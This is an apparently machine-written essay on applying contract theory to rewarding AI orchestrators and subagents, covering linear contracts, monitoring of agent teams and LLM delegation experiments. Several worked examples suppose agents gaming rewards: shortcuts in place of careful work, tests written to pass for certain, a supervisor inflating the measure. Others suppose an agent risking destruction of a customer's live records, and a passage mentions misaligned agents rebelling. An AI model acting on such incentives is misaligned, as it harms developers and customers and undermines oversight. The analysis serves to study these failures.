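Suppose the firm gives the test writer a quarter of output. The firm knows one way of working that would earn the test writer 1,500 on average after costs, but doesn't know what else the test writer can do. The test writer will choose another way only if it earns at least as much. Since the firm keeps three times what it pays out, it is sure to get at least 4,500 on average. *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models* (Walton and Carroll, 2022) uses these numbers to explain a result from *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015).

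The earlier test-writer example shows why other contracts do worse. The firm knows that ordinary care produces 4 on average at a cost of 1, and great care 6 at a cost of 2. The best contract for those options pays 3 for a result worth 7 and nothing otherwise, which assures the test writer of only 0.5 after the cost of its care. Suppose the test writer also has a free shortcut that produces a result worth 7 slightly more than one time in six, and otherwise nothing. The shortcut earns it slightly more than 0.5, so it stops taking care, and the firm is left with about 0.67 instead of 3.5.

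Carroll's proof improves on such a contract by replacing it with a straight line. On a graph of pay against output, the contract has three points: no pay at 0, no pay at 1, and pay of 3 at 7. The line from the first point to the last never falls below the contract, and it pays the test writer 3/7 of output. Because the test writer now also earns something for results worth 1, it can be sure of 0.71 by taking ordinary care. The firm keeps 4 for every 3 it pays, so its guarantee rises to 0.95. Carroll shows that a suitable line exists for any contract that guarantees the firm something. If the line starts above zero, the firm can drop the fixed amount without changing the agent's choice.

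It remains to find the best share. If a known option has average output m and cost c, a share b guarantees the firm

(1 − b)/b · (b·m − c)

This guarantee is largest at b = √(c/m), where it equals (√m − √c)². Great care gives the higher guarantee here, 1.07 at a share of 0.58. However, if the test writer turns out to have no other options, this cautious share leaves the firm with only 2.54, compared with 3 at a share of one half.

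Carroll shows that the result holds even if the agent has at most one option that the principal doesn't know about, as long as that option could be anything. It also holds if the principal knows the least that any given average output could cost to produce. But when the principal knows every option, the best contract can earn up to n times as much as the best share, where n is the number of options, according to Dütting and colleagues. The gap is large only if there are many options and both their outputs and their costs vary widely.

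### What the orchestrator knows

Walton and Carroll ask when this result extends from a single agent to a larger organisation, such as a supervisor with a worker. They treat everyone below the principal as one unit and find two conditions that together make a share the best contract:

- **Richness.** If the unit might respond to a contract with a certain pattern of results, it might also respond with any other pattern that has the same average output and earns it at least as much. The developer can't rule out that the team will find the best-paid way to reach a given average.
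- **Responsiveness.** Suppose a new contract pays at least as much as the old one for everything the unit might have done, and no more than the old one for something it would not have done. The unit still won't do that thing.

They then apply the conditions to three versions of a chain in which the developer pays the orchestrator, the orchestrator pays the subagent, and both payments depend only on output.

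In one version, the orchestrator knows everything the subagent can do. Both conditions hold, so the developer should give the orchestrator a share of the output. The same is true if the orchestrator supervises two subagents, as long as it can coordinate them. In that case, one subagent makes something that the other turns into the final output.

In another version, the orchestrator may know of options that the developer doesn't, but it suspects there are others it doesn't know about. It therefore chooses the subagent's contract for the payoff it guarantees, as the developer does when choosing the orchestrator's contract. A fixed share of output is again best for the developer, and the orchestrator can do no better than to pass on a constant fraction of what it receives.

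A share can fail if the orchestrator knows exactly as much as the developer. Suppose both know that the subagent can do nothing, produce 75 at a cost of 32, or produce 105 at a cost of 50. Both suspect other options and want the best guarantee. If the developer offers two thirds of output, the orchestrator would receive 50 for the smaller job and 70 for the larger one. It then works out its own best guarantee:

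1. The smaller job gives √50 − √32 = 1.41, and the larger one gives √70 − √50 = 1.30, so the orchestrator aims for the smaller job.
2. It passes on √(32/50) = 0.8 of its pay, which assures the subagent of 0.8 × 50 − 32 = 8.
3. Any other option that the subagent prefers must also earn it at least 8, which takes an average output of at least 15. The developer keeps a third of that, or 5.

No other share gives the developer a better guarantee, but a contract that isn't a fixed share can. Suppose the developer still pays 70 for an output of 105 but pays nothing for 75. The orchestrator then has to aim for the larger job, and it passes on √(50/70), or about 0.85, of its pay. The subagent can be sure of about 9.2. To earn that much in another way, the subagent must produce 105 at least 15.5% of the time, and the developer keeps 35 each time. The developer's guarantee is therefore 5.42, about 8%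 higher than with the best share.

The developer gains by refusing to pay for the result the orchestrator would otherwise settle for. A share could also get the orchestrator to aim for the larger job, but only if it were above 0.79, which would limit the guarantee to at most about 4.9. Refusing to pay for an output of 75 does not help if the orchestrator may know other options, since it might direct the subagent to one that sometimes produces 105 and otherwise nothing.

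An orchestrator that has read the server code and the subagents' earlier reports probably knows things the developer doesn't, so the cases that favour a share look more realistic. The developer could use the exception only if certain that the orchestrator had learned nothing on the job. A bigger doubt is that two of the three versions assume an orchestrator plans for the worst case, when training that rewards a high average score gives it no obvious reason to.

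### How to pay an orchestrator, not whether to have one

Walton and Carroll assume that the principal cannot contract with the agent directly, "for reasons outside the model". Their results therefore help in deciding how to pay an orchestrator that already sets the subagents' contracts, but do not show that the orchestrator should set them.

They do compare the arrangements briefly in *Supplement to "A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models"* (Walton and Carroll, 2022). The best guarantee is at least as high with direct contracting as with an orchestrator that knows every option, and at least as high with that orchestrator as with one that is unsure. Their formulas give these figures for the test-writer example:

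| Who sets the test writer's contract | Best share for the firm to offer | Firm's guarantee |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Firm | 0.58 | 1.07 |
| Orchestrator that knows every option | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Orchestrator that may know more than the firm but is unsure | 0.63 | 0.20 |

When everyone knew the options, the firm could earn 3 by offering a share, with or without an orchestrator. The difference in the table arises because unknown options affect the orchestrator's choice, and this effect adds to the margin a middle layer takes.

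Walton and Carroll illustrate this with a subagent that can produce 5 for certain at a cost of 1, or take a free shortcut that produces 5 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The firm offers half of output. If the subagent received this offer directly, it would work carefully, because it would earn 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 from careful work and only 1 from the shortcut. If an orchestrator received the offer instead, it could pay the subagent nothing, let it take the shortcut and keep 1. To get careful work, the orchestrator would have to pay at least 1.67, since the subagent would prefer the shortcut for any smaller payment, and it would keep only 0.83. The orchestrator therefore chooses the shortcut, and the firm earns 1 instead of 2.5.

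The ranking still doesn't settle who should set the contracts. The orchestrator in these models only writes the subagent's contract, whereas a real one also splits up the task and merges the results. A guarantee also describes only the worst case, so it is no higher when the orchestrator might know a much better way to write tests. A developer who expects the orchestrator to know a lot could reasonably accept a lower guarantee in return for a better average result.

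### Choosing the share at random

Carroll analysed only fixed contracts, but suggested that a principal could get a better guarantee by choosing a contract at random. He left open what the best random choice would look like. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, confirm that a random choice usually helps. In their model, the principal draws a contract by lottery and shows it to the agent before the agent acts. They prove that the principal loses nothing if every contract in the lottery pays the agent a share of output.

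They also work out the best lottery. Let U(b) be the most that the agent can earn from the known options, after costs, with a share of b. The best guarantee is the largest value of

U(b) / (−ln(1 − b))

For the test writer, this is largest when b is about 0.70. The firm then draws a share between 0 and 0.70, with half the draws below about 0.45, and its guarantee is 1.83, compared with 1.07 for the best fixed share. Drawing the share at random does better because the shortcuts available to the test writer don't depend on the draw, and no single set of shortcuts is the worst for every share.

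The agent can gain from a lottery too. In one of Kambhampati and colleagues' examples, the agent can produce 4 at a cost of 1, or 1.25 at no cost. The best fixed contract guarantees the principal 1.25 and pays the agent almost nothing, while the best lottery guarantees the principal 1.53 and almost always gives the agent a positive share. If the principal knows of only one option, the lottery's advantage grows without limit as the cost of that option approaches the value of its output.

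Kambhampati and colleagues find that, against the worst possible set of options, every share in the lottery earns the principal the same amount, so in that case a developer would gain nothing by ignoring the draw and offering the share it likes best. They also find that offering the agent a menu of contracts adds nothing. Their proof is for one agent that deals directly with the principal, so it supports lotteries for subagents whose contracts the developer sets, but not yet for an orchestrator that sets contracts of its own.

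### Known averages, unknown odds

A developer may know all the options but not the odds of each result. From past jobs, the firm might have a good estimate of the average value of tests written with great care, but a poor one of how often they are worth 1 and how often 7. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) studies a principal in this position and again finds that a linear contract is best in the worst case.

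Average pay under a share depends only on average output, so in the test-writer example a share of one half leaves the firm with 3 whatever the odds of each result, as long as the averages stay at 4 and 6 and the test writer breaks ties in the firm's favour. The contract that pays 3 for a result worth 7 is more fragile. If every result were worth either 0 or 7, with the same averages, the test writer would earn 0.71 from ordinary care and 0.57 from great care. It would therefore choose ordinary care, and the firm would keep 2.29 instead of the expected 3.5.

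Dütting and two co-authors had already proved this in 2019 for a single measure of output. Zuo extends the result to several measures, where the contract pays a separate share for each. For example, the firm could pay one share for the faults that the tests find and another for the amount of code they cover.

Zuo also considers a team whose members don't know the odds either and dislike that uncertainty. If any member's contract is anything other than a fixed amount plus constant shares, the only equilibrium that holds under all possible odds is one in which nobody makes an effort. This would be a reason for the developer to let an orchestrator vary the size of the subagents' shares but not the kind of contract. But this result depends on subagents avoiding unknown odds, and training them on an average score may not make them do so.

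### Actions that do great harm

In the first example, the firm could count on 4,500 only because output could not fall below zero. Carroll sets the lowest possible output at zero and warns that the model is unsuitable if an agent could gain a great deal from a bad action, such as by stealing everything it produces. According to *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, the result assumes that no action, such as corporate sabotage, could severely harm the principal. The institute does not want to rule out such actions for AI agents.

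Suppose an agent's reward is 25% of output but cannot go below zero. The agent can take a safe action that yields 80, or a risky one that yields 100 with probability 0.9 and −2,000 otherwise. In the invoice example, the risky action might be testing on the customer's live records, which is quick and realistic but could destroy them.

| | Agent expects | Developer expects |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Safe action | 0.25 × 80 = 20 | 0.75 × 80 = 60 |
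| Risky action | 0.9 × 25 = 22.5 | 0.9 × 75 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −132.5 |

The agent prefers the risky action whatever share b the developer sets, because it expects 80b from the safe action and 90b from the risky one. An orchestrator doesn't help if it also receives a share and cannot lose anything. It would see the danger to the customer's records and still expect to earn more by letting the subagent go ahead.

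Losses that stop counting at some point can cause the same problem without any reward contract. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, model an AI assistant that tries to maximise a user's satisfaction. The user's satisfaction stands at 10, and the user will leave if it runs out. The assistant has one answer left to give:

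- A moderate answer adds 10 with probability 0.9 and subtracts 20 otherwise, for an average of 7.
- A very detailed answer adds 10 with probability 0.95 and subtracts 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5.

The assistant can't lose more than the 10 it has, so the answers are worth 8 and 9 to it, and it gives the very detailed one. If it had more answers to give, it might instead become too cautious, because losing the user would also mean losing all later rewards. These are calculations about an ideal planner, not observations of language models.

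Carroll adjusts for a lower minimum by paying the agent a share of the amount by which output exceeds the worst possible output. With a minimum of −2,000 and a share of 1%, the safe action pays 20.80 and the risky one pays 18.90 on average, so the agent chooses the safe one and the developer keeps 59.20. In effect, the developer gives the agent 20 that it loses if the worst outcome occurs. But an agent that does nothing also gets the 20, and working safely adds only 0.80. If safe work costs the agent 10 in tokens and time, the share has to be at least 12.5%, which means the developer would pay at least 260 for a result worth 80.

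A training score is easier to adjust because it can go below zero. If the agent bears a quarter of the loss as well as the gain, its average score for the risky action is −27.5, and it chooses the safe one. This works only if the people who write the scoring rule recognise the harm and count it in full, and if the disaster occurs often enough in training for the agent to learn from it.

The developer could also make the risky action impossible, for example by using Ye and Tan's lists of permitted tools to deny the subagent access to live records. The agent would then choose the safe action with any positive share, and the developer would keep 60 at a share of 25%. But tighter restrictions make an agent less useful, and AISI lists how best to balance usefulness against the risk of harm as an open problem. A developer can also block only the actions it has thought of, and it offered a share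 because it couldn't list everything the agent might do.

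## When the AI supervisor measures the work but the developer sets the pay

A contract can reward an agent with a share of output only if somebody measures the output. In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025), a paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, the developer sets every contract and chooses the size of the team. An AI supervisor's only job is to make the measure of the team's output less noisy, and it doesn't assign work. The economist Korok Ray adapted the mathematics from a model of human firms in *Optimal Team Size and Monitoring in Organizations* (Liang, Rajan and Ray, 2008).

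### From effort to shares

Suppose n identical subagents work on a job. Each chooses an effort e at a cost of c·e²/2, and each unit of effort is worth q to the firm. Nobody can observe effort, so the contracts depend on a measure

y = total effort + noise

The noise has variance G(n)·σ², where G grows more than proportionally with team size n. Ray's reason is that coordination and communication problems make a large team harder to assess.

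A subagent receives a + b·y and, as in the single-agent benchmark, chooses e = b/c. Without a supervisor, the best share for a team of a given size is the benchmark's share with the team's noise put in:

b = q/(1 + r·c·G(n)·σ²)

A supervisor can reduce the variance to G(n)·σ²/m by spending m units of resources at a cost of k each. Liang, Rajan and Ray (2016), in *Performance monitoring by managerial teams*, suggest reading m as a sample size, with the supervisor making m checks and averaging the results. The firm can't see m, so it also offers the supervisor a contract, α + β·y.

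Extra checks do not raise y on average. They only make the supervisor's pay steadier, which it values because it is averse to risk. It therefore chooses m to minimise the burden of risk plus the cost of checking,

r·β²·G(n)·σ²/(2m) + k·m

which gives

m = β·σ·√(r·G(n)/(2k))

A larger β therefore buys more checks, and these reduce the risk for the subagents as well as for the supervisor. But the firm has to compensate the supervisor for the checks and for the risk it still bears. The best balance is

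β = b·√(n/2)

b = q − 2c·σ·√(r·k·G(n)/n)

The firm sets the fixed amounts a and α just high enough for everyone to accept, and keeps n·b²/(2c).

### The share stays the same and the team changes size

Ray's main result concerns noise that grows as a power of team size, G(n) = A·n^γ, with γ above 1. The subagents' share is then q − D·n^((γ−1)/2), where D = 2c·σ·√(A·r·k) contains all the conditions of the job. Adding a subagent brings in more effort but forces the firm to lower everybody's share. Profit is proportional to n·b², which is largest where b = (γ − 1)·(q − b). Solving for b gives

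b = q(γ − 1)/γ

D has dropped out. If the measure gets noisier or computing gets dearer, the firm leaves the share alone and changes the number of subagents, which is

n = (q/(2γ·c·σ·√(A·r·k)))^(2/(γ−1))

Ray calls this the invariance property. The same share is also best without a supervisor, for a team of (1/((γ−1)·A·r·c·σ²))^(1/γ).

When q, c, r and A all equal 1, γ = 2 and k = 0.01, the share is 0.5 in every row of this table.

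| σ | Subagents, no supervisor | Profit | Subagents, with supervisor | Supervisor's share β | Checks m | Profit |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.0 | 100 | 3.54 | 625 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 25 | 1.77 | 156 | 3.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | about 6 | 0.88 | 39 | 0.78 |

In the middle row, the supervisor lets the firm run 25 subagents instead of 2 and earn about six times as much. But if each check cost 0.0625 or more, the firm would do at least as well without a supervisor.

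The supervisor's own share does change with conditions. Profit is β²/c, so whatever lowers the share also lowers profit, and vice versa. A passage introducing Ray's simulations mistakenly treats the supervisor's share as constant and the subagents' as variable, but the formulas are clear. A noisier measure leads to fewer checks in total because the team shrinks, while the number of checks per subagent stays at 6.25 throughout the table.

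Invariance holds only if G is exactly a power function, and there is no obvious reason it should be. If the measure adds up a separate error for each subagent and the errors are independent, the variance grows in proportion to n, so γ = 1 and the model sets no limit on team size. If all the errors are identical, as they might be among copies of one model, γ = 2. If the errors are partly correlated, the variance is a mixture of n and n², which is not a power function.

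For mixtures like this, Ray proves the weaker result that the share still falls as noise rises, but by less than if the team's size were fixed. Suppose any two subagents' errors have a correlation of 0.25 and there is no supervisor. As σ rises from 0.25 to 1, the best team shrinks from eight subagents to two and the share falls from 0.42 to 0.29. A firm that had to keep four subagents throughout would cut the share from 0.70 to 0.13. The practical advice therefore still holds in a weaker form, which is to adjust the team first and the share second.

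Other assumptions can reverse even this result. In *Project Characteristics, Incentives, and Team Production* (2016), a model of human teams, the best team size grows with the project's risk, and incentives are more sensitive to risk when team size can adjust. That risk comes from the project itself and not only from measurement, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. In both models, cheaper monitoring leads to larger teams.

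Ray also concedes that invariance will probably fail if the subagents differ. With a noise variance of 1 and no supervisor, a subagent with c = 1 should get a share of 0.50 and one with c = 2 a share of 0.33. The server-code subagent and the test writer in the invoice example would be unlikely to have the same costs.

### Shares that add up to fourteen times the output

All 25 subagents in the example earn half of the same measured output. Together with the supervisor's 1.77, the shares add up to 14.27 times output. The firm can afford this only because the agents pay to take part:

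| | Average from share | Cost of effort or checks | Burden of risk | Fixed amount |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Each subagent | 6.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | −6.0 |
| Supervisor | 22.1 | 1.56 | 1.56 | −19.0 |

The firm collects about 169 in advance for a job worth 12.5 on average, pays out about 178 and keeps 3.125. With two subagents and no supervisor, the shares add up to 1 and each subagent pays in only 0.25, so the problem arises with the larger team that supervision makes possible.

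Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, argued that free riding gives the principal the new role of running pay schemes whose payments need not add up to the team's output. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, replied that whoever runs such a scheme also has a moral hazard problem, and offered this as a reason firms more often rely on active monitoring.

Ray's model still has the problem even though it includes monitoring. Once the firm has collected the 169, each unit of measured output costs the firm 14.27 and brings in 1. If one subagent did nothing, output would fall by 0.5 and the firm would gain about 6.6. The subagent would lose 0.25 in pay and save 0.125 in effort, so a secret payment of 0.13 would persuade it to do nothing.

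Limited liability rules out the scheme. If a and α cannot be negative, the firm pays out at least S of every unit of output, where S is the sum of the subagents' shares. Output in this example also equals S, so the firm's profit is at most S·(1 − S), which never exceeds 0.25. A single subagent with a share of one half already earns the firm that much (ignoring draws in which noise makes the measure negative), so the other 24 subagents and the supervisor add nothing.

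As with the upfront fee, the fixed amounts cause no problem if the reward is a training score. But risk aversion is then a doubtful assumption, since training usually maximises an average. If r is zero, the formula for m gives no checks, however large the supervisor's share. The model therefore needs agents that can pay in advance and dislike risk. An outside company that supplies an agent might meet both conditions, but a subagent that the firm runs itself probably doesn't.

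### Measuring each subagent separately

The shares add up to so much because one measure covers the whole team. Ray states that the results also hold when each agent's pay depends on its own performance signal, but the paper's appendix does not prove this. The claim is right if it assumes that each subagent's own measure gets noisier at the rate G(n) as the team grows. The formula for the share without a supervisor then stays the same, and so does everything that follows from it.

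The claim fails if the noise in a subagent's measure doesn't depend on how many teammates it has. With a variance of σ² for each subagent, the best share is q/(1 + r·c·σ²), which changes with every condition of the job. Each additional subagent adds the same profit, so the model no longer limits the size of the team. With σ = 0.5, the share is 0.8 and each subagent earns the firm 0.40, or 10 for a team of 25. Even if nobody can pay in advance, the firm can give each subagent half of its own output and earn 6.25 from the team, compared with at most 0.25 using a common measure.

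How the measure works therefore matters far more here than the exact size of the share. This fits the gains Wu and colleagues got from judging each subagent's report separately. Their judge reads one report at a time, and nothing suggests it would be less accurate with a larger team.

An AI supervisor cannot always measure each subagent's work separately. Rauh (2018) contrasts a pin factory with a restaurant. If the pins have no points and the division of labour is clear, the principal presumably knows who is at fault. In the restaurant, an unhappy diner may have disliked the food or the service, and a principal who sees only the team's result punishes the whole team. Similarly, a missing export button is clearly the web-page subagent's fault, but a wrong total could be the fault of the subagent that wrote the server code or the one whose tests should have caught the error.

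*Monitoring Teams*, another paper on how a principal should allocate its monitoring, cites earlier results in which measuring the team's performance works as well for the principal as measuring each agent separately. One is Holmstrom's result for risk-neutral agents. The firm can promise each of these agents the full value of output and recover the money through fixed payments. Without those payments, the two kinds of measure are far from equivalent, as the gap between 0.25 and 6.25 shows.

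### Paying for the checks directly

Ray assumes that the firm can't see how much the supervisor spends on monitoring. This is only partly true of an AI supervisor, because the firm can log every token and every check but can't easily tell whether the supervisor looked in the right places.

If the firm could buy checks at cost, it would not need to expose the supervisor to any risk. The same equations with β = 0 then give a team of 50 and a profit of 6.25, twice the profit under hidden monitoring. In this example, the firm therefore loses half of the possible profit by using a share of output to motivate a supervisor that produces no output itself.

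The share is also an indirect incentive to monitor. Liang and colleagues (2016) point out that a manager would monitor just as much if its pay depended on the noise alone. The share gives the supervisor a reason to limit the luck in its own pay, but no reason to care how hard the subagents work. A supervisor that could inflate the measure would also earn 1.77 for each unit it added. Paying the supervisor directly for checks removes this incentive, and it works even if the supervisor is indifferent to risk.

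Adding supervisors doesn't help much. When several managers contribute to the same measure, each relies on the others' checks, and Liang and colleagues find that one manager is best. Their formulas imply that a second supervisor in the example would reduce the team from 25 to about 17 and the profit from 3.1 to 2.1. If each manager instead produces a separate measure of the whole team, a second one raises profit only if the two managers' errors tend to cancel out. The gain just equals the extra cost if the errors are unrelated, and the firm loses money if they are similar, which is likely when both supervisors run on the same model. A second manager can also raise profit if working together lets the two measure each half of the team separately and much more precisely.

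### Whether aversion to risk is a preference for safety

Ray gives two reasons for assuming that AI agents dislike risk. First, a very low payoff might use up an agent's budget and shut it down. Second, r can instead stand for the weight the system gives to safety as opposed to innovation. On this reading, a stronger preference for safety leads to smaller teams, lower profits and, to Ray's surprise, less monitoring.

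The mathematics doesn't support the second reading. In every formula above, r appears only multiplied by σ², so making the agents four times as risk-averse has the same effect as doubling σ. A team that cares about safety therefore looks the same in the model as one with a bad measuring instrument. The model also has no unsafe actions to avoid, since a subagent chooses only how much effort to make, and at a given share that effort doesn't depend on r. The drop in monitoring isn't worrying either, because the number of checks per subagent doesn't change.

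Outside the model, risk aversion can make an agent safer. In the earlier example of the customer's live records, an agent indifferent to risk preferred a 0.9 chance of 25 to a certain 20. With exponential utility, an agent whose risk aversion r is above about 0.06 chooses the safe action, even though it bears none of the loss of 2,000.

But it does so only because it happens to lose its reward in the disaster. Risk aversion protects the customer only when what harms the customer also reduces the agent's reward. Suppose careful tests earn the test writer 1 or 0 with equal probability, depending on whether there is a fault to find, while tests that are bound to pass earn it 0.45 for certain. A risk-neutral test writer writes careful tests, which earn 0.5 on average. One with an r of 1 values that gamble at only 0.38, so it writes the useless tests.

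The best argument for building in risk aversion concerns a much larger risk, that of AI rebellion. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) argue that a misaligned agent that dislikes gambling with its resources would tend to make deals with humans instead of rebelling. They wrote a constitution describing constant absolute risk aversion, the attitude that Ray's exponential utility represents, and trained four models to adopt it as part of their character. The models had never seen the test's format, yet they did about as well as models trained directly on it, and two of the four generalised better to unfamiliar cases.

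So a developer may be able to choose r instead of taking it as given. In Ray's example with a supervisor, doubling r halves the profit, because the firm has to compensate the agents for the luck in their pay. A firm could avoid that loss by making the reward depend less on luck, for instance by measuring each subagent separately. Ray's model leaves out the benefit that Dhoot and colleagues have in mind, since none of its agents can rebel.

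Ray's practical reason is weaker than it looks. The assistant in the example from Jarne Ornia and colleagues became more reckless, rather than more cautious, when it had little left to lose. Constant risk aversion also means that an agent's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much it has left, which should matter to an agent that fears shutdown.

### What the model implies about who should set rewards

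If invariance held even roughly, the developer could set the subagents' share with little local knowledge. It would need to know the value of output and how fast noise grows with team size, and both might be similar across jobs. What the orchestrator learns on the job, such as how costly or hard to measure the work is, would matter mainly for the number of subagents. This suggests that the developer should fix the share and the orchestrator should choose the team.

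Ray does not analyse that division, or any other in which the supervisor decides anything besides its own monitoring. One passage describes a hospital's supervisor adjusting the incentives of diagnostic agents and the size of their team, but in the equations the designer sets both. The model is therefore not evidence that the developer is the better party to set rewards, because it contains no case in which anyone else sets them.

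Its formulas imply that the firm would lose money if it kept these contracts and let the supervisor choose the team. The supervisor earns 1.77 times the output and doesn't pay the subagents. Starting a 26th subagent on the same terms would earn it about 0.76 after the cost of extra checks and risk. The firm would go from a profit of 3.1 to a loss of 4.0, because every other agent would also collect its share of the new subagent's output. A fixed cap on the number of subagents, like those in Codex and Claude Code, would prevent this. The firm could also prevent it by paying each subagent for its own work and giving the supervisor a share of what is left, as in the earlier remedy for double marginalisation.

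## Whether AI agents respond to reward contracts as the models assume

Every model so far assumes that a subagent works differently when its reward changes. The legal scholar Noam Kolt doubts this, arguing in *Governing AI Agents* that incentive pay works by harnessing self-interest, which is "arguably absent" in AI agents. A firm might be able to build self-interest into them, but this could create the conflict that incentive pay is meant to solve, because an agent that cares about its own resources has a reason to serve itself at its principal's expense.

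Kolt also thinks incentive pay often targets the wrong problem. A chief executive who puts their own interests above the shareholders' has the wrong motivation, but a customer-service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation lacks competence. If the test writer in the invoice example doesn't know how currency rounding works, giving it a larger share of the value of the faults it finds won't teach it.

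The objection that AI agents lack self-interest is weak when the reward is a training score, because contract theory only needs behaviour to change with the reward. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) define an agent as having an incentive towards a behaviour if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. The objection is stronger when an agent only reads about its reward in a prompt. The reward then doesn't change the agent's parameters, and its response depends on how earlier training taught it to respond to such statements.

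### Shares that change the choice of model

The most direct test of a linear contract is in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*. An agent has to get questions answered. It chooses between a cheap and an expensive language model, sets a limit on tokens, and earns a share of the accuracy minus the cost of the tokens. The researchers first measured how accuracy rises with tokens for six open-weight models on 2,962 competition mathematics problems (MATH) and 12,032 multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro). The curve that fits is

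accuracy = M·(1 − e^(−k·(tokens − b)))

Here b is the number of tokens a model uses before it gets anything right, k is how fast accuracy then rises, and M is the highest accuracy the model can reach. On the mathematics problems, M is 50% for the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 and 82% for the three-billion-parameter version. Kolt's point about competence therefore holds for any one model, since no share can raise the smaller Llama's accuracy above 50%, but a large enough share can get the agent to use the larger version.

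The curves and token prices predict the share at which the agent should switch. The researchers compared these predictions with the behaviour of a bandit algorithm, a program that tries different options and gradually favours those that have paid best. The algorithm had 2,000 rounds of 16 questions each to learn from, with a new random share in each round.

| Cheaper and dearer model | MATH, predicted | MATH, learned | MMLU-Pro, predicted | MMLU-Pro, learned |
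| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Llama 1B, Llama 3B | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, DeepSeek 7B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Gemma E2B, Gemma E4B | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Llama 1B, Gemma E4B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Llama 1B, DeepSeek 1.5B | always Llama | always Llama | always Llama | always Llama |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, Gemma E4B | always Gemma | always Gemma | 0.41 | 0.41 |
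| DeepSeek 1.5B, Gemma E2B | not tested | not tested | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, Llama 3B | not tested | not tested | always Llama | always Llama |

Wherever the algorithm switched, the learned share was within 16% of the prediction, and it never switched where the theory predicted no switch. The theory predicted no switch on the mathematics problems, for example, because the small DeepSeek model uses nearly 1,000 tokens before it gets anything right, so the agent would prefer the small Llama even if it could keep the whole output.

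Small errors in the switching point can still lose the developer many points of accuracy, so it is much safer to offer slightly too much than slightly too little. For the two Llama models on MATH, the paper's formulas imply that the developer should offer a share of 0.37, just enough to get the larger model. The developer would then keep 44.6 points of accuracy, compared with 37.2 under the best share for the smaller model. But the trained algorithm didn't switch to the larger model until the share reached 0.41. An offer of 0.37 would have got the smaller model and left the developer with only 29.9 points, while 0.41 would have left it with 42.3.

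Whoever sets the share therefore needs a record of how the agent has responded before. The principal in the paper had 3,000 rounds to find a good share. An orchestrator that exists for one job has no such record, but the firm's logs of past jobs might provide one.

The experiment doesn't settle Kolt's question about self-interest, because the researchers built the payoff into the algorithm. They also gave it the share and its logarithm as inputs, matching the form of its payoff in the theory. The result shows that a program designed to maximise profit can do so despite the noise in language models' answers. That helps predict how an outside company running such a program would behave, but it is much less useful for predicting how a language model will treat a reward of its own.

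### Agents that read about their reward

The same paper includes a small test of this, in which three larger language models replaced the algorithm in turn: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 35B and DeepSeek R1 70B. The prompt listed the two Llama models and their token prices, the current share, and the results of the last 20 rounds.

Over 200 scored rounds on MATH, all three agents chose the larger Llama more often as the share rose, and the increase levelled off near the predicted switching point. Qwen and DeepSeek chose it too often at low shares. All three agents also set their token limits too low and stopped raising them once the share passed the switching point. According to the paper's formulas, the limit should rise from about 610 tokens per question at a share of 0.4 to about 800 at a share of 1.

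These models responded to the contract in the right direction when they had two options, but poorly when they had to decide how much to spend. The exact figures from the earlier calculations are therefore doubtful for agents that only read about their contracts. For example, the calculation in which the orchestrator's margin cost the firm half its profit assumed that effort rises smoothly with the share.

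The prompt also told the models to maximise profit, so the test measures how well a language model can act on an incentive when instructed to, not whether it would do so without the instruction. Researchers could test this by keeping the contract in the prompt and removing the instruction.

### Contracts that change at every step

Earlier experiments used agents that learned directly from their rewards. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) studied multi-step tasks in which the principal offers a new contract at each step and never pays less than zero. The agent learns its best response to the contracts, then the principal improves them, and this cycle repeats. On small, randomly generated decision trees, the principal came within 1–2% of the best possible result, even though it recommended the best action at only about 90% of the decision points.

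A harder test was the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a 7-by-7 grid for 50 steps. An agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. Selfish agents take both, although taking a coin of the other colour earns an agent only 0.2 and deprives the other agent of a chance to earn 1. The principal learned payments that raised the agents' total reward to the level of full cooperation. These payments amounted to just over 30% of that total. When Ivanov and colleagues trained new agents under the same payments, total reward stayed close to that level, and the agents followed the principal's recommendations in 80–90% of situations.

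Ivanov and colleagues then spent the same budget by giving each agent a constant share of the total reward. This did much worse, because it rewarded agents too much in some situations and too little in others. The result is consistent with the case that a linear contract gives the best guarantee to a principal that doesn't know what its agents can do, since this principal could see every action and had a long training period in which to learn that. It suggests that the party with detailed knowledge of each step can do better than a constant share.

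The method also needs access to the agents' estimates of how much each action is worth to them. A developer might get these estimates from subagents it trains itself, but not from those of an outside company. The agents tested were also small networks that learned to play one game, so their response to payments is what one would expect from their training.

*History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make money matter to agents that have no built-in interest in it. The agents in the paper already know how to do the task, and learn only whether to do it themselves or pass it on. They can pay each other in virtual money, which is separate from the task reward. An agent with more money can get more help later, so it has a reason to earn money if help raises its task reward. This answers part of Kolt's objection, but only for agents that last long enough to spend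 what they earn.

### Penalties that weaken the checks

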